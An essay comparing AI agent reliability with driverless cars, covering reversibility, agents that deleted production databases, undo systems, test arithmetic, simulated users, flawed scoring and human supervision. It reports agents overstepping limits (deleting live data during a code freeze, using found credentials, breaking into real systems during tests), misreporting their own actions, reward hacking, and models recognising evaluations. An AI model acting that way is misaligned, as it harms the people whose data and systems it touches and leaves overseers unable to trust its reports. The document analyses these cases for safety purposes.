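Holding an email, payment or deletion in a queue gives someone time to cancel it. The delay is useless if nobody checks the queue, and nobody can recall a message after it is sent.

A second action can sometimes offset one that has already taken effect, as a refund offsets a payment. Engineers call this compensation. It can be partial, as when a refund returns the customer's money but not the overdraft fee that the wrong payment caused. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and would require explicit permission for the last group.

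Nothing can make a secret private again once someone has read it. A company can replace a leaked password, which limits the later harm, but it can't replace a patient's medical history. Correcting a wrong result also doesn't undo the decisions people based on it. If a manager closes a branch because an agent's sales report left out a month of revenue, correcting the report won't reopen the branch.

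### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the running system. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he ran one anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The data was recoverable all along, but Lemkin could easily have given up on it, because he was relying on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him how bad it was. Replit then began automatically separating live databases from development databases, and started work on a mode in which the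 agent can plan but not act.

A deletion in April 2026 did more harm. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a login problem while working on a test system, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were on the same volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, so PocketOS lost access to both and began rebuilding its records by hand.

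PocketOS got all its data back because its host, Railway, also keeps disaster backups at another site, as *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, explains. But it could not recover the time lost to the outage, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put at 30 hours.

If someone had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give it commands, and the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that the tools available for a task determine what share of its actions can be rolled back, and that this share is known before work begins. That may be true in principle, but PocketOS's staff would have had to know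 that the API lacked the dashboard's delay.

The third case involves a permanent loss. According to the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources, an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge* in October 2026, weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" instead of AI, so the agent's role is in dispute. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to cut the whole season again from the surviving raw footage.

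Kaya and colleagues compare the Replit and PocketOS cases with one from February 2026, in which an agent deleted DataTalks.Club's database and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, restored it a day later from an internal copy. In all three cases, the agent's instructions did not prevent the deletion, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports the same kind of recovery. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered from Dropbox.

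### Keeping the backup out of reach

An undo mechanism therefore needs protection from the agent itself. An agent can destroy a backup without malice, because a backup looks like clutter. In a second experiment, Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models ordinary database chores, such as freeing disk space, and prepared no backups beyond what each system keeps by default. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent losses, the only thing lost was a spare copy of the orders table. One task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy.

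Permanent losses also depended on the database. Agents caused them in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite but in none of the 432 trials on Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. MySQL would probably lose less data permanently in practice, because the researchers had purged a log that could have restored some of it.

Restricting an agent's permissions gives only partial protection. The vendors' recommended restrictions generally stopped agents from deleting whole tables but let them delete rows, which many jobs require. The researchers also planted an administrator's password in a table. The agents read and used it in only 24 of 4,032 restricted trials, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Larger models may behave differently, although PocketOS's agent, which used a much larger model, also used a credential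 it happened to find.

### Noticing in time

Someone also has to notice the mistake before the backup expires, the email leaves the queue or colleagues build on the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined how often agents notice mistakes on their own. It used Claude to trace the original error in 95 failed runs, most of them attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

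All these runs had failed, so the sample leaves out errors that agents noticed and fixed, and the result can't show how often agents catch their mistakes. It does show that agents usually had enough evidence to catch the mistakes they missed, and a separate reviewer reading the same record might have caught them.

The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for that record. In at least one in five of the damaging trials that Kaya and colleagues ran, the agent gave no usable description of what it had done, usually because it had run out of turns. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Lemkin's agent made the opposite mistake and reported that a loss was permanent when it was not.

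### Undo systems made for agents

Researchers have been designing undo systems for agents for at least two years. *GoEX* (2024) proposed letting an agent act and having the user check the results afterwards, with limits on the damage it could do and a way to undo its actions.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead holds everything back until the end of a task. The agent edits a shadow copy of its files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox while a program checks the task as a whole. Suppose an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to the company chat. Each step looks routine, and the program detects the leak only by following the key from the log to the message. In 45 test workflows with risks like this, unprotected agents broke the rules every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the violations, while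 Cordon stopped all 45. These were the designers' own tests. Cordon also can't recall a message after releasing it.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) handles actions that have already taken effect by pairing each one with an action that undoes it, logging what the agent does, and running the undo actions in reverse order if the task fails. This gets difficult when agents work side by side. If one agent places an order and another has already packed it, cancelling the order also means stopping the second agent.

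An agent restored to an earlier point can pay the same bill twice. Ordinary software attaches a unique key to each payment request so that the bank can ignore duplicates, but a restored agent writes its request afresh, and the new key may not match. The agent can also repeat the mistake that made it fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to prevent this by giving the restored agent information from its earlier attempts.

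Little of this research has reached the products people use. Hapuarachchi examined 38 coding agents and agent platforms and found none that could compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems. Hapuarachchi also collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features on real work. Recovery was complete in 19, partial in 54, unsuccessful in 45 and unclear in the rest. Rollback led to full recovery in only 1 of 15 reports. Logs had the best results, with full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and no failures, because people could use them to work out what had gone wrong and repair it by hand.

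Those figures are not failure rates, because 98 of the 128 reports rest only on public bug trackers, where people rarely write about an undo that worked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) has the same bias. It collected 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among those with a known outcome, 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss. Despite the bias, these cases show that people cannot easily repair everything a software agent breaks.

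### The break-even failure rate

How much unreliability a company can accept depends on what its failures cost. Let a successful task be worth *V* and an average failure cost *C*. Delegating pays, on average, if the failure rate is below

break-even failure rate = *V* / (*V* + *C*)

In an invented example, a task is worth $200 and each failure costs $20 to undo. The agent breaks even at a failure rate of 200/220, or about 91%, so it could fail nine times in ten and still be worth using. If someone spends $50 of time checking each task, the break-even rate drops to 150/220, or about 68%, which is still far higher than most agents' failure rate on the work people give them.

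Now suppose that 5% of failures cost $1 million each, perhaps because the agent leaks the customer database, and the rest still cost $20. The average failure then costs about $50,000, and the break-even failure rate falls to about 0.4%.

Some of those expensive failures may be preventable if someone notices them in time, for instance while the file is still in an outbox. In the table, a failure caught in time is assumed to cost $20, not including the cost of checking.

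| Share of million-dollar failures caught in time | Break-even failure rate | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| 99% | 28% | 72% |
| All | 91% | 9% |

The curves fitted to METR's data imply that the best agents succeed at 93% to 98% of tidy one-hour tasks. That success rate is too low for the first two rows of the table and more than high enough for the last two. A good outbox would help this company more than another year of progress in models.

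The calculation is fragile because it depends on the frequency of an event the company may never have seen. At the 0.4% break-even rate, the million-dollar failure happens about once in 5,000 tasks. A company that runs ten tasks a day would have a nearly even chance of avoiding one in its first year, and could easily conclude that its agent was safe. Success rates don't help much, because they count a $20 failure and a $1 million failure alike. *It’s time to be right* calls for benchmarks that record how serious failures are, and the Princeton study's safety metrics are a start.

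### How often agents act irreversibly

The largest published measurement of irreversible actions is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual commands that agents issue, from customers who use Claude through its API. Claude classified each call from its context and judged 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also judged that 80% of the calls had some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a human in some way. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

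The 0.8% figure supports the reply to the driving comparison, but less strongly than it seems to, because it is a share of commands, and companies delegate whole tasks. If every task took forty commands, as the discount-code repair did, there would be about one irreversible action for every three tasks. Those actions could be spread over as many as 32% of tasks, or concentrated in a much smaller share, such as customer service tasks.

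The sample also over-represents reversible work. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and a long coding session adds many more calls than a short job. Claude could not see customers' wider systems, so it could not determine whether a backup existed. A command to delete a storage volume looks the same whether the host keeps the data for 48 hours or erases it immediately. Some calls were probably tests with no real effect, which biases the figure in an unknown direction.

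Whether an action can be undone is also different from how serious it is. Nobody can unsend an email with a typo, but the typo hardly matters. A company can correct a wrong price in its database, but by then it may have been selling at that price for a week.

Anthropic also studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

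This is a sensible way to supervise reversible work, where a bad edit is easy to reverse afterward, but stepping in after an email has been sent is too late. People also watched less closely when the work was harder, with humans involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones.

Asking users to approve every action does not solve this. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic says that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Willison likewise doubts that asking someone to click "OK" every few steps will make them act safely. Asking only about irreversible actions would make better use of their attention. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8% for such actions, a user running forty-command tasks would get about one request every three tasks instead of forty per task. That depends on a program that can sort the actions correctly, and PocketOS's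 deletion shows how hard this can be.

### Which work resembles driving

The table sorts common kinds of agent work by what a company can do after a mistake, assuming its backups work and the agent can't reach them.

| Work | After a mistake | Resemblance to driving |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code on a branch | Revert the change | Slight |
| Drafting messages for a person to send | Discard the draft | Slight, while the person still reads it |
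| Changing a live database | Restore a backup, at the cost of some downtime or recent data | Moderate |
| Research and reports | Correct the text, but not the decisions people based on it | Moderate, and greater the longer the error goes unnoticed |
| Payments and orders | Ask for a refund or cancellation, which the other side may refuse | Strong for large sums |
| Publishing, or handling confidential data | Limit further harm | Strong |
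| Operating physical equipment | Repair or compensate | Nearly complete |

The last row already has some entries. The riskier groups of calls in Anthropic's sample included some for moving containers of metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water, around a laboratory. These calls may have been simulated.

Most of this work can also wait, unlike driving. A company can hold a payment or a deletion for 48 hours while someone reviews it, which makes an otherwise irreversible action reversible. That isn't possible when the work is urgent. Anthropic's sample also included agents that traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, and holding a trade for two days would defeat its purpose. An agent that shuts down a computer network during an attack can't wait either. Much like a driver, these agents must act before anyone can check the action, and they can't undo it afterward.

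## Testing agents in simulation before release

If nobody can undo or delay an action, developers have to find its failures before release. People who expect agents to spread faster than driverless cars think software has a large advantage because programs, unlike cities, can be copied. To rehearse the discount-code repair, a programmer copies the shop's code into a sandbox, fills a database with invented orders and sets the agent to work. The code, the tests and the database software are the same ones the agent will use after release. The programmer can run a thousand copies of the sandbox at once, and if an agent wipes the table of orders in one, the programmer deletes that copy and starts another.

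### How developers simulate driving

The simplest way to simulate driving is to replay recorded sensor data to a new version of the software and see what it would have done. But the traffic in a recording can't respond. If the new version brakes where the old one kept going, a van recorded behind the car drives straight through it. Waymo therefore considers replay insufficient and relies on closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to the car.

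Once the simulated car leaves the recorded route, a closed-loop simulator has to supply views that no camera captured. According to Waymo (2026), software that rebuilds a scene from recordings produces broken images when the new route strays too far from the original. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a simulator from the chip maker Nvidia, adds that such software works poorly on unfamiliar or fast-changing scenes.

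Both companies now use generative models to fill in the missing views. Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and it produces readings for the car's laser sensors as well as its cameras. Engineers can rerun a real drive to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding, or add snow, a tornado or an elephant. An automated critic checks for bad driving in the millions of miles the cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

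Simulated driving is good for finding faults, but it is weaker evidence that few remain, because the simulator makes errors too. A simulated elephant may not move like a real one, and Waymo says that image quality gets harder to maintain the longer a scene runs. A copied program avoids both problems, because the shop's tests return the same results in the sandbox as they would outside it, however many commands the agent has run.

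### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent completes *n* test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The tester can then be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*.

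Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The table shows their result for deaths alongside two others that follow from the same formula.

| What the tests must show | Clean record needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more deaths than human drivers cause (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
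| No more reported injuries than human drivers cause (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles | About nine weeks for the same cars |
| Fewer than one failure in 10,000 agent tasks | 30,000 tasks | 30 hours for 1,000 copies of an agent, at an hour a task |

These are minimums, because a single failure during testing raises the requirement by more than half, to about 435 million miles or 47,000 tasks. Measuring a failure rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require data from about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, an equally precise estimate would require about 960,000 tasks, which a thousand copies could finish in 40 days.

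RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road. That is roughly what happened, as Waymo's cars had still driven too few miles to report a separate result on deaths more than five years after paid driverless rides opened to the public.

This arithmetic holds only if the test tasks and the real ones are, in effect, random samples of the same work. If they always were, the driving record would tell us little about agents. Suppose the sandbox leaves out a kind of task that makes up 1% of the real work, and the agent fails at a tenth of those. In use it will fail about once in 1,000 tasks, even if it passed all 30,000 tests, and another million tests of the same sort would not reveal the problem.

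The tests also have to be independent, and the scoring has to catch the failures. Thirty thousand attempts at the same hundred tasks show much less than single attempts at 30,000 different tasks, since agents tend to fail repeatedly at particular tasks. If the scoring detects only half of the failures, a clean record on 30,000 tasks shows a failure rate below one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000. Engineers who fix each failure and rerun the same tests until the agent passes them all have shown only that it passes those tests.

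### Simulated customers

Many agents deal with people, who can't be copied into a simulation, so developers usually have a language model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works on τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

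The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the simulator on which it did best. The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might say only that she needs help with a return. GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and wrote a short message 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people.

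More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told one simulator about the differences they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but overall it resembled people less.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can both underestimate and overestimate how well an agent does with real people. They sorted shopping tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five runs with simulated customers, then gave 18 of the tasks to real people. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded with 39%. Some of the difference is chance, because an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes. But changing only the model that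 played the customer also moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76% across the full set of shopping tasks.

The simulated customers also represented some people worse than others. The agent succeeded with 51% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the African American Vernacular English speakers. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss the difference in success rates.

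The people in both studies were also playing a part, with no luggage or money of their own at stake, so the gap between simulated and real customers may be larger. Errors of this size would still allow a rough comparison between two agents, but they make it impossible to certify an agent as 99.9% or 99.99% reliable, because at that level a few unusual customers in every thousand determine the result.

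### Mistakes in automatic scoring

Running thousands of tests a day requires a program to grade them. τ-bench's program compares the shop's final database with the expected one. The people playing customers judged 33% of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partial successes. They also judged that 71% of the conversations it failed were successful. Customers aren't always the better judges, since they may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. But the disagreement is far too large to treat a perfect score in testing as equivalent to a perfect record in real use.

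Programming has better automatic checks than most work, but they still miss a lot. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The Decoder reported that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

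Some automatic tests reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It urged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but estimated in a later audit that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. A benchmark with so many faulty tasks can't distinguish an agent that is 99% reliable from one that is 99.99% reliable.

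Faulty scoring does more harm when developers use it for training. In reinforcement learning, an agent may learn to get the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined the training of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. In roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes, the model recognised a constraint and then justified bypassing it. In 42% of those episodes, it argued that the tests wouldn't check. The share did not rise during training, so the environments probably weren't rewarding this behaviour directly. But an agent with this habit will look better in a sandbox than it is, and more tests with the same scoring won't expose the problem.

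### Forecasts compared with real use

Few developers have published a comparison of test results with what happened after release. The largest is in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's reply with one from a new model. They counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, and compared those rates with the rates in real conversations after the new model's release.

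In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is close enough to be useful. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the method also failed to beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

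Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real one, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for people who think agents can be tested in simulation, because engineers can improve the copy. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the likely main fault.

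Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because a single run may involve hundreds of commands that read or change outside systems. Rebuilding those systems as they stood at the time is often impractical, and running an unreleased agent on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the outside systems, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model a copy of the code as it stood during the session, a record of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

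A second model then tried to tell real sessions from imitations. When the imitations were made without those aids, it mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. When they were made with the aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what it would get by guessing. The researchers also found roughly the same rates of misbehaviour when they replayed sessions with the model that had produced them. Simulation can therefore come close to real use for coding, where the company already has most of what the agent works with.

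This method has limits that matter for long tasks. OpenAI says the method can't measure misbehaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If an agent's task involved 200 messages, a slightly rarer fault could still spoil about one task in a thousand. For chat, the method also regenerates only one reply, so the user can't react to it, much as the traffic in a replayed drive can't react to the car. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating several turns, but a single reply can't show how an agent's mistake would affect the next hour of work.

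Users change what they ask once they see what a new agent can do, so last month's requests only partly resemble next month's. Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for requests that make the agent fail. Suppose an agent obeys one malicious email in 10,000. Its test record might look excellent, but an attacker who can try 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then send it to every company that uses the same agent. The 3/*n* rule assumes that nobody chooses tasks to make the agent fail, which drivers can mostly assume about other people on the road.

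### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and almost the same share of replayed ones, 5.1%. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, but in about 27% of runs of evaluations designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated.

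Researchers mainly fear that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards. In 2026, however, some models behaved badly during tests and gave being tested as the reason.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had reviewed its records after OpenAI revealed that OpenAI models being tested had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

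In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, but changed its mind after rerunning parts of the record with altered evidence. Mythos 5 did not act meaningfully differently when given stronger signs that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now calls the behaviour reckless and the reasoning biased.

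The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was working on a copy of the whole internet and stopped attacking when it realised that it wasn't, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.

Training in simulation may have encouraged this. Anthropic found no single cause, but it notes that much of its training takes place in simulations, so a model in doubt may tend to assume it is in one. That assumption is usually right in training, but an agent that has practised on thousands of disposable databases might make the same assumption about a live one.

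Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 incident and ran its models through the simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the setting was fake. The simulation therefore can't show how often they would do the same to a real company, no matter how many times Anthropic runs it.

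In the first review, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't carry over to other work, because all six came from one partner's faulty set-ups. Anthropic's earlier tests had never given a model both mixed signs about whether its environment was real and a task with no permitted solution, so its models first faced this combination on the real internet.

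A properly sealed sandbox would have prevented these four incidents. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the agent to attack anything, and its products have safeguards that were off during the tests. But poor isolation does not explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

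### Work that can be rehearsed

Testing in simulation works best when the company owns everything the agent touches and a program can recognise a bad result. For example, to test an agent that moves records from an old database to a new one, the company can copy both databases, run the move a thousand times with different faults added, and compare every record afterwards. Much programming is similar, as long as the tests are good and somebody still judges whether the code is fit to keep. For these tasks, a weekend of simulation can reveal failures that would take years to appear in real use.

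Matching invoices to payments is a little harder to test. A company can replay last year's invoices, for which it knows the right answers, but those invoices won't include next year's new suppliers or frauds. In customer service, simulated customers can cheaply expose an agent's more obvious faults. Zhou and colleagues recommend that people then complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

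Research reports are easy to generate in a sandbox but very slow to grade. If an expert needs an hour to judge each one, 30,000 reports would occupy a full-time reviewer for about fifteen years. When agents browse the open web, negotiate with strangers or defend a network, the company can't reproduce the important part of their work in a simulation. These agents are the most like self-driving cars, because the rare cases turn up mainly in real use, so the company can collect trials for the 3/*n* rule only as fast as it does business. A company whose agent negotiates ten contracts a day would need more than eight years to reach 30,000 contracts, and it would probably replace the model many times before then.

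## How much human supervision remains where agents are in use

Rehearsal can't cover every kind of work, so companies keep people on hand to catch what it misses. How much those people still do is the most direct test of whether agents have stalled, are running late, or have arrived only in some work. People supervise driverless cars and agents in four main ways:

| Supervision | Driving | Agents |
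|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Tesla's early motorway software, which asked the driver to confirm each lane change | A coding agent that asks before every command |
| A person watches and can interrupt | A safety driver at the wheel | A programmer who reads the commands as they scroll past |
| A person helps when called | A remote assistant | An agent that stops to ask before it buys something |
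| A person checks only the result | A safety team that studies crash records | A reviewer who reads or tries out the finished work |

Each row requires less human attention than the one above it and leaves less chance of stopping a mistake before it does harm. An agent can fall into several rows. It might read files without asking, wait for approval before sending an email, and submit the finished job for review.

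### Remote assistance for driverless cars

When a Waymo car can't tell whether a lane beside roadworks is closed, it sends the question and its camera views to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path. The car still does all the steering and braking, and it can reject the advice.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most about 2% of the fleet, including parked cars, can be getting help at any moment. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were getting help 2% to 4% of the time. The New York Times put Cruise's operations staff at 1.5 people per car, but that figure includes many other jobs.

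Remote assistants also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin sent a remote assistant a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the stopped bus, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

A small staff is enough only while the cars get stuck at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars first requested confirmation from a human assistant, the requests piled up, and cars stood in junctions until an answer came. Waymo suspended the service, then changed the software so that cars would rely less on confirmations during a power cut.

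Suppose a remote assistant takes a minute to answer each request from a car. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour at random times, about 50 assistants are busy on average, and 70 are enough to handle the requests. But if 500 cars ask in the same minute, those 70 assistants need about seven minutes to reach the last one, which is a long time for a car to block a junction. Losing the connection is worse. *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes ten cars that stalled in a busy San Francisco street in August 2023 after losing contact with their control centre.

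Stalled agents could pile up in the same way, because a company's agents often share one model and the same outside services. If a supplier changes its login page overnight, every agent that orders from that supplier may stop to ask for help in the same hour. But most of them can wait without blocking anyone, so a small support staff is safer for agents than for cars.

### Removing the safety driver

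A safety driver can usually correct a software mistake by taking over. Without a driver on board, the mistake can kill someone, and remote staff can do little to prevent it, because a car at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second and a remote assistant needs several seconds just to take in the scene. So the software has to handle every emergency by itself from the first day the driver's seat is empty, including kinds too rare for the test drivers to have met. Waymo took three years to get from its first tests with an empty driver's seat to a driverless service for the general public.

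Companies removed drivers gradually, starting in quiet suburbs and good weather, but any one ride either has a person in the driver's seat or does not.

Users of agents can mostly avoid such a leap by loosening control one kind of action at a time. A shop might let its agent read orders freely in January, draft replies in February and issue refunds under $20 in March. A car, by contrast, either has a driver in the seat or doesn't. But some single permissions are still similar to removing the driver, such as letting an agent make large payments or publish confidential data without asking. A company needs evidence about rare failures before granting those permissions, much as Waymo did.

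People can also give up control of an agent without deciding to. Anyone can see that a driver's seat is empty, but someone who approves forty of an agent's requests an hour without reading them looks the same in the company's records as someone who reads every one.

### Two large programs rewritten by agents

The clearest cases of agents working without a person reviewing each step are two ports, which are rewrites of an existing program in another programming language. One was of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that people download over 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had up to 64 copies of Claude at a time rewrite its 535,496 lines in Rust, which took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

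Sumner did not read every line. Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make over a million checks, and they worked unchanged on the new code because they were written in a different language from the program. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and they had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching this process. When he found a problem, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. One such problem was that the agents were replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins to get parts of the program to compile. He also read much of the new code alongside the old. He merged the port only after every test passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running.

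The port introduced 19 known faults that the old version did not have, and the team has fixed them all. In one case, a placeholder that an agent had left in the code cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. The million checks missed this fault, presumably because no test used that many files.

Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since 17 June. Sumner says barely anyone noticed, and Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model that did the port, so he has an interest in the port's success. But he published a list of the port's faults, and users have no reason to keep quiet about crashes.

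GitHub, the Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's code, ported the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust more gradually. The port produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led most of the work, with a team supporting him. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's accounting, the project required about $120,000 in AI costs and roughly three weeks of his own time. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents.

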